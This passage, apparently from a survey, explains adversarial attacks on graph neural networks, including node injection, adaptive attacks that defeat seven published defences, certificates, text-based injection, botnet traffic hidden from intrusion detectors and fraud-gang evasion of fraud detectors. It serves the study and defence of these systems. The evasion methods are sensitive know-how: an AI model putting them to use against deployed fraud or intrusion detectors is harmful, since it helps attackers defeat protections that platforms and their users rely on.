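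On Citeseer, adding HAO to TDGIA cut the damage to undefended models from 5.3% to 1.5% and raised the damage to defended models only from 0.6% to 2.5%. QUGIA did about equally well against both. Liu and colleagues gave the surrogates in the competing attacks the same architecture as the victim model, so a poorly matched surrogate doesn't explain QUGIA's advantage.

An injected node that is hard for a homophily filter to detect can still be easy to detect in other ways. The new account copies most of an existing profile, which is what a duplicate check would look for. When features are continuous, the changed ones all take the lowest or highest value in the graph, which is also easy to spot. Liu and colleagues did not test a check for duplicates or for extreme values.

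Homophily is also less useful for detecting edge edits. Gosch and colleagues point out that edge attacks don't produce the unusual homophily values that injection does, so a threshold would catch few of them. An attacker can connect the target to nodes that belong to another class but have features similar to those of the target's class.

An owner could measure detection directly by setting an alarm threshold on the clean graph and counting how often an attack triggers it. An alarm that flags the 1% of nodes with the lowest homophily raises 27 false alarms on Cora. The detection rate at that threshold is the share of injected nodes and targets that fall below it. The owner should repeat the count on a normal week's changes, since new users may also look unlike their first few contacts.

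### When the right answer changes

A person can check that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but can't check a graph with thousands of nodes by looking at it. Changing edges may also change the correct label, because edges are part of the evidence for it. If a paper loses its citations to theory papers and gains several to papers on neural networks, a sensible reader might change its label too.

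Gosch and colleagues studied this with artificial graphs, for which they could calculate the right answer. They drew the graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, which works as follows:

- A coin flip assigns each of 1,000 nodes to one of two classes.
- Each node receives 21 random features from a bell curve centred on its class's mean. The two means are K standard deviations apart, so a larger K makes the features more informative.
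- Two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%. An average node then has about 3.2 neighbours from its own class and 0.7 from the other, as in Cora.

They then added a new node and attacked it. To judge whether the attack had changed the node's correct class, they used the Bayes-optimal classifier, which calculates the more probable class from the features, edges and known labels. No other classifier makes fewer errors on average.

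The referee's reasoning is nearly a vote. An edge to a class-A node is 4.2 times as likely if the new node belongs to A (0.63 / 0.15), so each neighbour adds or subtracts ln 4.2, or about 1.44:

log-odds of A ≈ evidence from the features + 1.44 · (neighbours in A − neighbours in B)

Before counting its features, a node with three neighbours in A and one in B has odds of almost 18 to 1 in favour of A. Adding three edges to B changes the odds to about 4 to 1 against A. At K = 1, a typical node's features contribute only 0.5 to the log-odds, about a third of what one neighbour contributes and too little to restore the original answer.

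The table gives the share of targets for which the referee's answer changed when the attacker used the whole budget on edges to nodes in the other class.

| | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referee's accuracy from features alone | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Referee's accuracy with edges | 91.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Answer changed by 1 edge | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
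| Answer changed by 3 edges | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Budget equal to the target's degree | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Budget of degree plus two | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The 99.4% figure follows almost directly from the budget rule. If an attacker adds as many opposing neighbours as the target already has, plus two, the other class always wins the vote by at least two, and only unusually strong features can outweigh that margin. The formula predicts that the answer changes for about 99.6% of targets at K = 1 and 53% at K = 3, close to the measured values.

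These percentages count targets for which the budget *allows* a graph that changes the correct label, so they don't mean that 99.4% of successful attacks are invalid. If one edge flips the model's prediction while the referee's answer stays the same, the attack has exposed a real error, whatever else the budget allows. Success rates that count every flip within the budget, like those in Nettack's original tests, are a problem because they can include flips where the referee's answer changes too.

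### Over-robustness

Suppose the model and the referee give the same answer on the clean graph. The model can then make two kinds of mistake after an attack. In an adversarial example, the attacker's changes alter the model's prediction but not the referee's answer. Gosch and colleagues call the opposite case, where the referee's answer changes but the model's prediction doesn't, over-robustness. A model that always predicts the same class can't have adversarial examples, but it is over-robust at every node it classifies correctly if an attacker can change that node's right answer.

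They measure robustness as the number of edge changes a prediction withstands, divided by the node's degree and averaged over the nodes. They then compute the share of this robustness that lies beyond the point where the referee's answer changes. If a prediction withstands ten new edges but the referee's answer changes at the third, only the first two count as useful robustness, and the other eight, or 80%, count as over-robustness.

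Every graph neural network tested was over-robust when the edges mattered. At K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the target's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness to a deliberately weak attack. This attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are closest to its own. The referee uses the new neighbours' known labels, whereas a GCN receives only their features, which look much like the target's. Under Nettack, which picks more harmful edges, the share was 11.4%.

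Gosch and colleagues supplied the missing labels by applying label propagation, which spreads the known training labels along the edges, on top of the GCN's predictions. This cut over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing test accuracy. They also found that under strong attacks, models ranked in the same order whether or not the measure took the referee into account, while under weak attacks the order could change considerably. Comparing models is therefore safer than relying on the absolute numbers, provided the attack is strong.

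Whether over-robustness is a fault depends on what the label means. The referee gives the most probable class on the assumption that edges arise in the ordinary way. If criminals take over a genuine account and its contacts change as a result, a model that keeps predicting "genuine" has missed real evidence. But if a fake account buys friendships with genuine users, it is still fake, and the referee's answer would wrongly switch to "genuine". Gosch and colleagues call the most probable class the node's ground truth, which fits the first case better than the second.

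### What carries over to real graphs

The artificial graphs match Cora's average numbers of same-class and different-class neighbours, but they have two equally large classes instead of seven, their edges form independently of one another, and they contain no very well-connected nodes. Gosch and colleagues also ran tests on a second random model that does produce such nodes.

The result depends most on K, which we can't measure directly on a real dataset. The accuracy gained from using edges gives a rough estimate of it. This gain is 23 points at K = 1, similar to the 26 points that Kipf and Welling found on Cora. Their gain on PubMed was under 8 points, which lies between the values for K = 2 and K = 3. This suggests that the degree-plus-two budget is a more serious problem on Cora than on PubMed, although their models were trained with few labels and were not optimal classifiers.

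To check this directly on real data, Gosch and colleagues added edges between each target node in Cora-ML and nodes of one other class. The median target that started with a single neighbour kept its predicted label after more than ten additions. This looks like over-robustness, but they could only conjecture it because they had no way to determine the correct label after the edges were added. The new neighbours again had features similar to the target's, so they gave the model little evidence for a different label.

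An evaluator with a real graph can still do several useful things:

- Report success separately for each number of changes, and as a share of the target's degree. A flip after one new edge on a node with ten neighbours is much stronger evidence of a model error than a flip after 12.
- Count how many of the target's neighbours belong to its old class after the attack, and give a separate success rate for targets where that class is still the most common. This is a crude version of the referee's vote.
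- Run label propagation and a features-only classifier on the altered graph as substitute referees. If both still give the old label, the model's error is hard to excuse. If both change, the case is doubtful.
- Show people a sample of altered nodes with their text and neighbours, mixed with unaltered ones, and ask for the right label. The same exercise can test detection if they also mark the nodes that look manipulated.

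In some applications, the correct label is known in advance. In the earlier threat model for a fake-account classifier, the account must keep sending spam, so "fake" remains the right answer however many friends it gains. The platform's owner can skip the proxy checks for whether the correct label has changed and focus on whether five new friendships and three new accounts would stand out from normal daily activity.

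## Testing models that have a defence

Most defences rely on a regularity in known attacks, such as their tendency to link a target to nodes unlike it. An attacker who knows the defence can avoid that regularity. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) sorted 49 published defences by how they work and found that almost none of the original papers included a test against such an attacker. They then attacked seven of the most popular defences.

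### How defences work

Before each layer, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity between the current vectors of the two nodes on every edge. It removes edges with a similarity below 0.1 and gives more weight to the more similar of the remaining neighbours. To get the weights, it divides each similarity by the node's total and takes the exponential of the result.

Suppose a target's four neighbours have similarities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. GNNGuard drops the last one because it is below the cut-off of 0.1. The others have shares of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, which become weights of 1.65, 1.45 and 1.13 before degree normalisation. The third neighbour is only a quarter as similar as the first but has 69% of its weight. Because the shares lie between 0 and 1, no surviving neighbour can have less than 37% of the largest weight. Most of the protection must therefore come from the cut-off, which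 an attacker can evade by choosing nodes with a similarity just above 0.1, much as HAO does for injected nodes.

Pro-GNN tries to repair the graph. It treats the adjacency matrix as something to learn, starting from the graph it receives (A) and adjusting a copy (S) while it trains a GCN on that copy. The adjustments minimise:

L_train(S) + β₁ · ‖S − A‖² + β₂ · roughness + β₃ · rank penalty + β₄ · Σ |Sᵢⱼ|

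The β₁ term keeps S close to the original graph. Roughness is high when S connects nodes with different features. The rank penalty favours a matrix made up of a few strong patterns, which we would expect if papers cite mostly within their subfields. The last term removes weak edges. Every update of S requires decomposing the whole matrix, so the method is slow even on small graphs.

Robust aggregation changes how the model combines neighbours and leaves the graph alone. Soft-Median-GDC, by Geisler and colleagues, first replaces each node's neighbours with the 64 nodes that a random walk from it reaches most often. It then finds the median of their vectors and gives less weight to vectors far from it. In the averaging example, the target and its neighbours score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and the attacker adds a node that scores −1.6. The median is 0.3. If each weight is exp(−distance / 0.5), the new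 node gets about 1% of the total weight, and the weighted mean is 0.36, compared with an unweighted mean of −0.10. A second such node lowers the weighted mean only to 0.30. A third moves the median to −0.7 and flips the label, so the attacker now needs three edges instead of one.

Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns:

minimise over θ: the maximum of L_train( f_θ(A′) ) over all permitted graphs A′

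In adversarial training, the owner repeatedly finds changes to the graph that hurt the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies correctly despite them. This assumes the owner starts with a clean graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that if an attacker has already poisoned the graph, the training may reinforce the attack by teaching the model to give the same answers for graphs close to the poisoned one. They left adversarial training out of their tests partly for this reason, and partly because earlier gains against edge attacks had come from additional tricks such as self-training.

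### Building an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The attacker usually finds the part of the defence that stops an ordinary attack, replaces it with one that does not, and optimises the attack against the modified model. The attacker then tests the resulting graph on the original defence.

Some defences take almost no work to adapt an attack to. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes that share too few features, then runs the GCN on the filtered graph. Ordinary Nettack wastes its budget on edges that the filter removes, so the adaptive version is limited to edges that the filter keeps. Mujkanovic and colleagues had a first version of this adaptive attack working in about half an hour.

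SVD-GCN took three days. It describes the adjacency matrix as a sum of patterns, its eigenvectors, and keeps only the strongest ones. Most new edges don't fit those patterns and nearly vanish. The gradient of this step is too unstable to follow, so the attack replaces the step with an approximation. It keeps the cleaned version of the original graph and adds each new edge, multiplied by an estimate of how much of it will survive:

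Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ) / 2

Here P is the projection onto the patterns that SVD-GCN keeps, and Pᵢᵢ is the share of a change at node i that the projection preserves. Suppose this share is 0.9 for a well-connected paper and 0.1 for an ordinary one. An edge between two ordinary papers then has weight 0.1, and an edge between an ordinary paper and the well-connected one has weight 0.5. The attack therefore favours edges to well-connected nodes, although a plain GCN would give those edges little weight.

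The table shows how the attacks dealt with all seven defences.

| Defence | What it does | How the attack gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes that share few features | Considers only edges that the filter keeps |
| SVD-GCN | Keeps only the graph's strongest patterns | Weights each edge by how much of it survives |
| Pro-GNN | Learns a cleaned graph | Ignores the rank penalty and plans on several models with different random starts |
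| GRAND | Trains on copies with some nodes' features blanked, and penalises disagreement between them | Uses one copy per training step and fixes the randomness |
| GNNGuard | Removes or down-weights edges between dissimilar nodes | Keeps the cut-off from erasing the gradients |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and down-weights uncertain features | Follows the gradient directly, with one constant changed for numerical stability |
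| Soft-Median-GDC | Down-weights neighbours far from the median | Computes distances to all nodes, so that absent edges have gradients too |

If the gradients remain useless, an attacker with one target can instead use a greedy search like Nettack's. The search scores each possible edge at the target or one of its neighbours by running the defended model itself. For a target with four neighbours in a graph of 2,485 papers, this takes about 12,400 runs per change. It works on any defence, and it was usually the strongest attack on single nodes.

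To poison the whole graph, Mujkanovic and colleagues combined Metattack's gradient through training with PGD's method of adjusting all the edge flips together. This attack, Meta-PGD, sometimes stalled when started from an unaltered graph, so they started it from changes that had already worked on another model.

### How the seven defences held up

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran the tests on Cora-ML and Citeseer, using both poisoning and evasion attacks against single nodes and the whole test set. They chose the defences before running any experiments. They tuned each defence, and the undefended GCN, to withstand adaptive attacks better without losing accuracy on the clean graph, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the results.

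Adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks planned on an ordinary GCN. Robustness here is the area under a curve of accuracy against budget, so this is not a 40-point fall in accuracy. For attacks on the whole graph, only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges counts. Suppose a defended model's accuracy falls in a straight line and reaches that level when the attacker has changed 10% of the edges. If an adaptive attack brings it to the same level by changing 6%, the area shrinks by 40%.

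Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. SVD-GCN was by far the worst. Its accuracy fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the edges in Cora-ML, or about 100. GRAND and the soft-median model kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than originally reported. GRAND was a good choice on Citeseer but less so on Cora-ML, so an owner can't assume that a defence that works on one graph will work on another.

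The strongest attacks also differed between defences. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft-median model. This makes sense for GNNGuard and the soft-median model, which filter or down-weight neighbours but cannot restore a genuine neighbour that the attacker has removed.

The study limited only the number of edge changes, and for single nodes it allowed up to twice as many changes as the target had edges. Many of those changes could alter the correct label, as Gosch and colleagues showed with artificial graphs. The comparison with the GCN is more reliable than the absolute figures because the study used the same budgets for both models.

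### Reusing the attacked graphs

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs as a test set, so anyone with a new defence can run it on them without designing an attack. If accuracy collapses on any of the graphs, the defence isn't robust in the worst case. Graphs altered to attack Pro-GNN were especially effective against other models.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. When every attack was tried on every model, the attack built for a model was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases. SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the test had not included the graphs designed against it.

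Later work has started to use these methods. *GPromptShield* (2026) tests its defence on the published set, which it reports as about 2,700 graphs with budgets of up to 15% of the edges. *RGDM* (2026) describes a defence that adds synthetic structure to the graph before training. In one test, the attacker knows this and runs Metattack on the augmented graph with a 25% budget. The model still did better with the defence than without it on every dataset, but *RGDM* cautions that this supports robustness only to the tested attacks at that budget. An outsider could normally change only the original graph, so a more realistic attack would alter that graph in anticipation of the augmentation.

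### Graph transformers

In a graph transformer, every node can receive information from every other node, and the model learns how much weight to give each one. Edges no longer determine which nodes exchange messages, so the model takes in the graph's edges through other inputs, such as each node's degree or the number of steps between two nodes. These inputs are whole numbers, so a gradient attack that uses fractional edges cannot compute a gradient through them.

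Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, built adaptive attacks for five such models. They required each replacement to give the same predictions as the original model on any ordinary graph, to vary smoothly between graphs, and to add little computation. Graphormer learns one vector for each degree, so the attack gives a node with degree 3.4 a blend of 60% of the vector for degree 3 and 40% of the vector for degree 4. To measure distances, the attack treats an edge of weight p as having length 1/p. A full edge has length 1, and an edge of weight 0.01 has length 100, so it rarely creates a shortcut.

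The study's most striking result is that node injection could halve a model's accuracy in whole-graph classification by changing 2% of the edges. Each graph was a tree of retweets of one news story, and the model had to decide whether the story was fake. The attacker added users from other trees, with their real features, so the attack didn't depend on implausible profiles. The trees averaged 58 nodes in one dataset and 131 in the other, so 2% is about one to three retweets. With two classes, half of even a perfect score is no better than chance. Not all transformers were this vulnerable. One called SAN was surprisingly robust on both datasets, while some others did considerably worse than a GCN.

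On CLUSTER, a node-classification dataset of artificial graphs, the transformers were by contrast consistently more robust than message-passing models at small budgets. Each graph has six clusters with one labelled node apiece, and the model must assign every other node to a cluster. Most of the attack's changes involved the labelled nodes, and even random changes did substantial damage. The attack became much weaker when Foth and colleagues excluded edges to those nodes from it. Much of the damage therefore occurred because the task provides so little information, and some of the changes may have altered the correct answer.

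The adaptive attacks also made adversarial training possible. To save computation, the researchers updated the attacker's changes and the model's weights together, several times on each batch of graphs. On the fake-news task, this made Graphormer far more robust but helped a GCN very little. They attribute the difference to the transformer's flexibility, since it can learn to ignore a suspicious neighbour, whereas a GCN's formula fixes how much each neighbour counts. They tested this training only on whole-graph classification, so how much it would help node classifiers is unknown.

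### What an attack proves and what a certificate proves

An attack that flips a node's label with four changes gives only an upper bound on the model's robustness at that node, because a better attack might need only two. If an attack fails, another may still succeed. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it is a mathematical proof that no permitted change up to a given size will alter the prediction. If a certificate covers one change and the best known attack needs four, the smallest successful attack takes two, three or four.

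Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, obtain certificates by voting. They divide the graph's edges among T subgraphs using a fixed rule, run the model on each subgraph, and let the results vote on the target's label. Changing an edge affects only one subgraph, so it can switch at most one vote and reduce the winner's lead by at most two. The prediction is safe against this many changes:

M = ⌊ (c₁ − c₂ − t) / 2 ⌋

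Here c₁ and c₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If 22 of 30 subgraphs vote "fake" and 8 vote "genuine", the label stays "fake" after any six edge changes, or any seven if ties go to "fake".

An injected node with many edges could still change many votes. To prevent this, a second version splits each edge into two one-way edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. An injected node can then change only one vote, however many edges it has. In the fake-account threat model, five new friendships and three new accounts would count as eight changes, so a lead of 17 votes would be enough. The guarantee doesn't cover edits to the target's own profile, because the proof relies on a changed node being unable to influence other nodes in most subgraphs, and the target's own features are present in all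 of them.

Li and Wang report that about 70% of test nodes are both correctly classified and certified against 200 changes. The formula requires at least 400 subgraphs for that. Their version of Cora-ML has 8,416 edges, so each subgraph would contain about 21 edges among 2,995 papers, and nearly every paper would have no neighbours. Edge changes cannot affect a network that ignores edges, so the 70% is impressive only if it beats the accuracy of such a network.

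Voting also takes more time. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, using 80 subgraphs increased test time from 1.1 to 107 seconds and lowered accuracy from 72% to 68%. With the one-way version, the certificates on this network covered up to 50 changed edges and nodes.

Another common method is randomised smoothing, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe as classifying many randomly altered copies of the input and taking the majority answer. That answer changes slowly as the input changes, which makes a guarantee possible. In practice the guarantee usually relies on sampling, so it has a small chance of being wrong. In Li and Wang's comparison, a smoothing method for node injection used 50,000 samples for 99% confidence and took 1,658 seconds on Cora-ML, while voting took about seven seconds.

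These certificates assume that training was clean. To cover poisoning, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, split the edges into parts and train a separate model on each. The guarantee can never exceed half the number of parts, so 800 parts cover at most 400 edge changes. Each part then contains almost no edges, so the method adds new ones between nodes that the part's own model confidently places in the same class. This kept accuracy on the clean graph at around 76%, compared with about 79% for a single GCN. They count a certificate as meaningful only where it beats a network that ignores edges, and by that standard they dismiss the edge guarantees in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) as vacuous. Their own method depends on homophily, and predicting the new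 edges takes too much computation on a graph the size of OGB-arXiv.

### Whether the attacker knows the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues want adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, to be the standard test, and argue that anyone who proposes a defence should first make a reasonable effort to break it. Ngo and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark for a setting in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy, and left adaptive attacks out of its scope. Their positions still overlap. Ngo's group did include an adaptive version of PR-BCD, and Mujkanovic's group accept that attacks planned without knowledge of the defence matter for security, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything.

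An adaptive attack estimates how few changes could break the model, so it is the relevant test for a claim of robustness. An attack that ignores the defence estimates how often an uninformed attacker would succeed. That estimate can be more useful to an owner deciding how much to spend on protection, but it holds only while attackers don't know about the defence.

Attackers may not need much information. The code for many defences is public, and adapting Nettack to Jaccard-GCN took half an hour. Changes planned against one defence often work on another, so an attacker who suspects a defence but doesn't know which one could plan against Pro-GNN. To estimate the risk from uninformed attackers, an owner should therefore include changes planned against other defended models. Using only a plain GCN as the surrogate means assuming that the attacker hasn't considered defences.

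## Testing attacks under the limits of deployed systems

The owner of a deployed system builds the adjacency matrix A and the feature matrix X from data such as texts, insurance claims or network traffic, and an outside attacker can influence only this data. To add an edge, for example, the attacker may have to make a payment or open a connection.

### Turning feature vectors into text

Many models get their node features from an encoder, a language model that converts text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Most lists of numbers don't correspond to any readable text, so an attack that optimises the numbers directly is likely to produce features that nobody could create by writing.

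Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, measured how much damage an injection attack loses when the new nodes need real text. Their attacker sees the whole graph and every label except those of the test papers, but not the victim model, which the owner has already trained on clean data. They tried two ways of producing the text:

- Inversion optimises an embedding as usual, then uses a second model to reconstruct a text from it.
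- Prompting asks GPT-3.5 for a harmful paper directly, such as one that mixes several subfields or is unlike the papers it will link to.

The table gives a GCN's accuracy under the most damaging variant of each method. The encoder, GTR, produces embeddings that all have length 1.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 75.9% | 87.9% |
| Optimised embeddings, no text | 31.1% | 21.5% | 38.3% |
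| Inversion | 66.7% | 64.8% | 58.6% |
| Prompting | 80.8% | 70.8% | 75.4% |

Prompting kept 11% of the original damage on Cora, 9% on Citeseer and 25% on PubMed. Inversion kept more (37%, 20% and 59%), but it produced incoherent texts that a human moderator would probably notice.

Inversion weakens the attack so much because the reconstructed text has a different embedding from the one the attack optimised. On Cora, the average cosine similarity between the two embeddings was 0.14, so they were almost unrelated. Adding HAO, the homophily term of Chen and colleagues, raised the similarity to 0.76. HAO pulls the optimised embeddings towards those of real papers, which makes them easier to invert but also less harmful before inversion.

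### Choosing words instead of embeddings

The problem is easier when the features only record which words occur in a text. The attacker can then choose the words and ask a language model to write a passage containing them. Lei and colleagues built such an attack, WTGIA, for features based on a vocabulary of 500 words. Its texts did about as much damage as the word lists they came from, but requiring the texts to stay on topic weakened the attack.

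They also derived how many harmful words a fake paper can contain without failing a similarity check. Suppose the target paper contains k listed words, the fake paper may contain m, and the owner removes edges between papers whose cosine similarity is c or less. The largest possible number of words that don't occur in the target paper is:

b = ⌊ m − c · √(m · k) ⌋, or zero if this is negative

If both papers contain 19 listed words and c is 0.1, the fake paper can use 17 words from other subfields and share only two with its target. Raising c to 0.5 reduces those 17 words to nine. A longer word list also gives the attacker more freedom, because b grows with m in the formula.

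Longer word lists are harder to turn into readable text, and the language models left out more of the required words as the lists grew. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack was strongest when each list contained about 10% of the vocabulary, or 50 words, and weakened beyond that. On these two datasets, lowering the accuracy of a model with a similarity filter by 10% required word lists about as long as the longest list for any real paper, or longer. Lei and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3 to write the texts. Current language models could probably fit more words into a readable abstract, so these limits may be looser now.

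The attacker also has to guess how the owner converts text into features, a problem that better writing wouldn't solve. On Cora, the five variants of WTGIA lowered accuracy from 86.5% to between 35.3% and 52.5% when the owner used the same word-based features as the attacker. When the owner used GTR instead, accuracy fell only from 87.2% to between 76.9% and 83.8%. The variant that did the most damage with word-based features did the least with GTR. Texts from the inversion attack, which Lei and colleagues designed for GTR, had almost no effect on a model with word-based features.

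An owner can also classify the text with a language model and give it little or no information about neighbours. On PubMed, a language model that used no neighbours was 89.8% accurate, which is better than the unattacked GCN, and injected nodes could not affect its predictions. On Cora, the language model's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.8% under attack when it used neighbours, and it was 67.9% without them. The attacked GCN with word-based features did far worse than the language model, but the unattacked GCN did about eight points better, so an owner who rarely faces attacks would give up a lot of accuracy for the protection.

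### Reusing the features of real papers

Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026), in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, avoid impossible embeddings by drawing each new node's features from existing nodes of a chosen class. Their attack poisons models that pass a language model's embeddings to a graph neural network. For each new node, it runs an evolutionary search like EvA's. Each candidate consists of a list of edges and a class to draw features from, and the attack judges it by this score:

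fitness = α · (average change in confidence within two hops) + β · PageRank

PageRank measures how often a random walker would visit the new node, and α and β weight the two terms. The attacker needs the victim's confidence scores but no surrogate model.

The table gives the accuracy of One-for-All, a victim model, after it trained on the altered graph. "Best rival" is the competing injection attack that did the most damage at the larger budget.

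| Dataset | No attack | 1% new nodes | 5% new nodes | Best rival at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.0% | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| PubMed | 71.7% | 60.8% | 42.1% | 43.1% |
| WikiCS | 76.3% | 71.7% | 61.4% | 61.0% |
| OGB-arXiv | 75.4% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| Products (sample) | 83.5% | 79.0% | 69.1% | 69.5% |

The attack lowers accuracy by a large amount, but its lead over the best rival is never much more than a point, and on WikiCS the best rival, WTGIA, did slightly better. The size of the drop on PubMed is uncertain because the paper gives a clean accuracy of 71.7% in one table and 76.2% in another for what appears to be the same model.

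These results don't measure how much weaker the attack would be if it had to produce readable text, because it never produces any. An attacker could recreate the features with readable text by copying a real paper, but a duplicate check could easily catch the copy. A paraphrase might get past the check, but its embedding would differ somewhat from the one tested.

The attack also depends heavily on the confidence scores. On WikiCS, with 5% new nodes, removing the confidence term left accuracy at 66.8% instead of 61.4%, so the attack lost more than a third of its effect. Removing PageRank made almost no difference. On a live service, an attacker would have to post each candidate node and wait for the model to process it to get those scores. If a hypothetical run used 20 candidates per generation and ten generations per new node, adding 135 nodes to Cora would take 27,000 trial graphs.

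### Adding connections to network traffic

In network intrusion detection, the attacker can create edges by sending traffic. In *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024) assume that an intruder already controls at least one machine in a company's network and wants to hide its malicious traffic. The intruder knows some of the network's addresses but cannot see or edit the detector, its graph or the software that records the traffic.

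The detector works on flows, which are short records of which machines communicated, for how long, and how much data they exchanged. In a flow graph, each endpoint (an address and port number) is a node and each flow is an edge. One of the two tested models, E-GraphSAGE, classifies these edges. The other, LineGraphSAGE, turns each flow into a node and links flows that share an endpoint, so the task becomes node classification.

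This setting rules out many of the changes that attack algorithms use. The intruder can add flows but cannot delete existing records, so strict rewiring is impossible. Venturi and colleagues also left out an attack that falsifies the sender's address, because many networks block such traffic. In their main attack, each compromised endpoint opens a few extra ordinary connections to random destinations. These connections appear in the graph without the destination having to agree to them.

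The experiments used recorded traffic from two public datasets, CTU-13 and ToN-IoT, with a separate detector trained for each of five botnets and eight other types of attack. Before the intruder's changes, E-GraphSAGE and LineGraphSAGE both detected more than 90% of malicious flows on average. Adding one ordinary flow per compromised endpoint was enough to make E-GraphSAGE miss most of the botnet traffic. LineGraphSAGE was more robust, but its detection rate also fell below 50% in most of the botnet tests once the intruder added more than five flows per endpoint.

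Venturi and colleagues call this a negligible number of new connections, but one flow per endpoint can add up to a lot of traffic:

| Test set | Malicious flows | Flows added at one per endpoint | Added per malicious flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | 20,284 | 13,755 | 0.68 |
| Virut botnet | 1,797 | 1,739 | 0.97 |
| Menti botnet | 204 | 201 | 0.99 |
| Denial of service | 4,630 | 202 | 0.04 |

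For Virut and Menti, the intruder has to add almost one ordinary flow for every malicious one. The added flows are only about 2% of all the traffic in either test set, so they may well go unnoticed unless the owner tracks the activity of individual machines.

The denial-of-service detectors withstood the attack. Venturi and colleagues suggest this is because the intruder controlled only 202 endpoints. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors also withstood a test that added 20 flows per endpoint, for a total of 4,040 added flows, or 0.87 per malicious flow.

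Adding new endpoints was much less effective. A single new endpoint had no visible effect on E-GraphSAGE. The model's detection rate approached zero in almost all tests when the intruder added 1,000 endpoints with 20 flows each, but those 20,000 flows are more than twice the total in the Menti test set. Injection is therefore not always the more practical option. An attacker who already controls some nodes and can create edges without anyone's consent can have a larger effect with fewer changes by adding only edges.

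Using a graph did protect the detectors against a simpler attack, in which the intruder altered the duration and size of malicious flows. A conventional classifier's detection rate on CTU-13 fell to about 10%, while the graph models' rates hardly changed. But using a graph also made the detectors vulnerable to added flows.

In these experiments, Venturi and colleagues edited recorded traffic instead of sending any. They took ordinary flows from the recordings, replaced the source addresses with those of compromised endpoints, and added the edited records to the test data. Each edited flow is realistic on its own, but this method doesn't show whether a firewall would have blocked the flows or whether an analyst would have noticed a machine contacting random destinations.

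Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *GIANT*, argue that an attacker limited to random changes is too weak and that one with full knowledge of the graph is too strong. Their attack also only adds flows. It builds a hypothetical line graph from the traffic, selects endpoints for the new flows, and then optimises the flows' features, without assuming how the owner builds the graph. They report that the attack works on detectors with different graph constructions, using two public datasets from cloud and internet-of-things networks. This matters because an intruder usually won't know which construction the owner chose, and Venturi and colleagues found large differences between two ways of representing the same traffic.

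### Fraud gangs

Fraudsters often work together, which lets them share the cost of fake accounts and protect several members at once. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) simulated such gangs on three real datasets: news articles shared on Twitter, reviews on Yelp, and 122,792 claims from an anonymous insurance company. After the model is trained, the gang adds nodes to the graph so that the model labels the gang's existing fraud nodes as harmless. The gang can see the whole graph and some of the labels, and it plans the attack on a surrogate model.

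Their attack, MonTi, uses a transformer to choose the features and edges of all the new nodes together. It can give some new nodes more edges than others, whereas earlier attacks fixed the number of edges per node in advance. The table shows the share of fraud nodes that three specialised fraud detectors missed before and after the attack. The attack used a plain GCN as the surrogate.

| Detector | News | Reviews | Insurance |
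|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0% → 88.4% | 29.8% → 55.6% | 16.4% → 18.6% |
| PC-GNN | 55.6% → 89.4% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 16.2% → 19.8% |
| GAGA | 21.7% → 41.3% | 28.0% → 29.6% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

The insurance results show how misleading a test on a plain GCN can be. The same attack raised the share of missed fraud from 27.7% to 99.5% when the victim was also a GCN, but by between two and 12 percentage points against the specialised detectors. The results for CARE-GNN and PC-GNN on news look far worse, but these detectors were already missing about half of the fraud before the attack.

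An exact copy of the detector's architecture wasn't always the best surrogate. On the review data, CARE-GNN's rate of missed fraud rose to 31.9% when Choi and colleagues planned the attack on CARE-GNN itself, and to 55.6% when they planned it on a GCN. They found a similar gap for PC-GNN. This may be because these detectors choose which neighbours to use, which could make their gradients less useful for planning an attack. Gradients were also less useful against several of the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked.

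Choi and colleagues also tested how much the attack depends on unusual features. They gave the new nodes the features of randomly chosen real nodes and optimised only the edges. On the news data, this version did 74% as much damage to CARE-GNN as the original attack and 65% as much to PC-GNN, but only 18% as much to GAGA. An attacker limited to believable content could therefore still do serious harm to CARE-GNN and PC-GNN.

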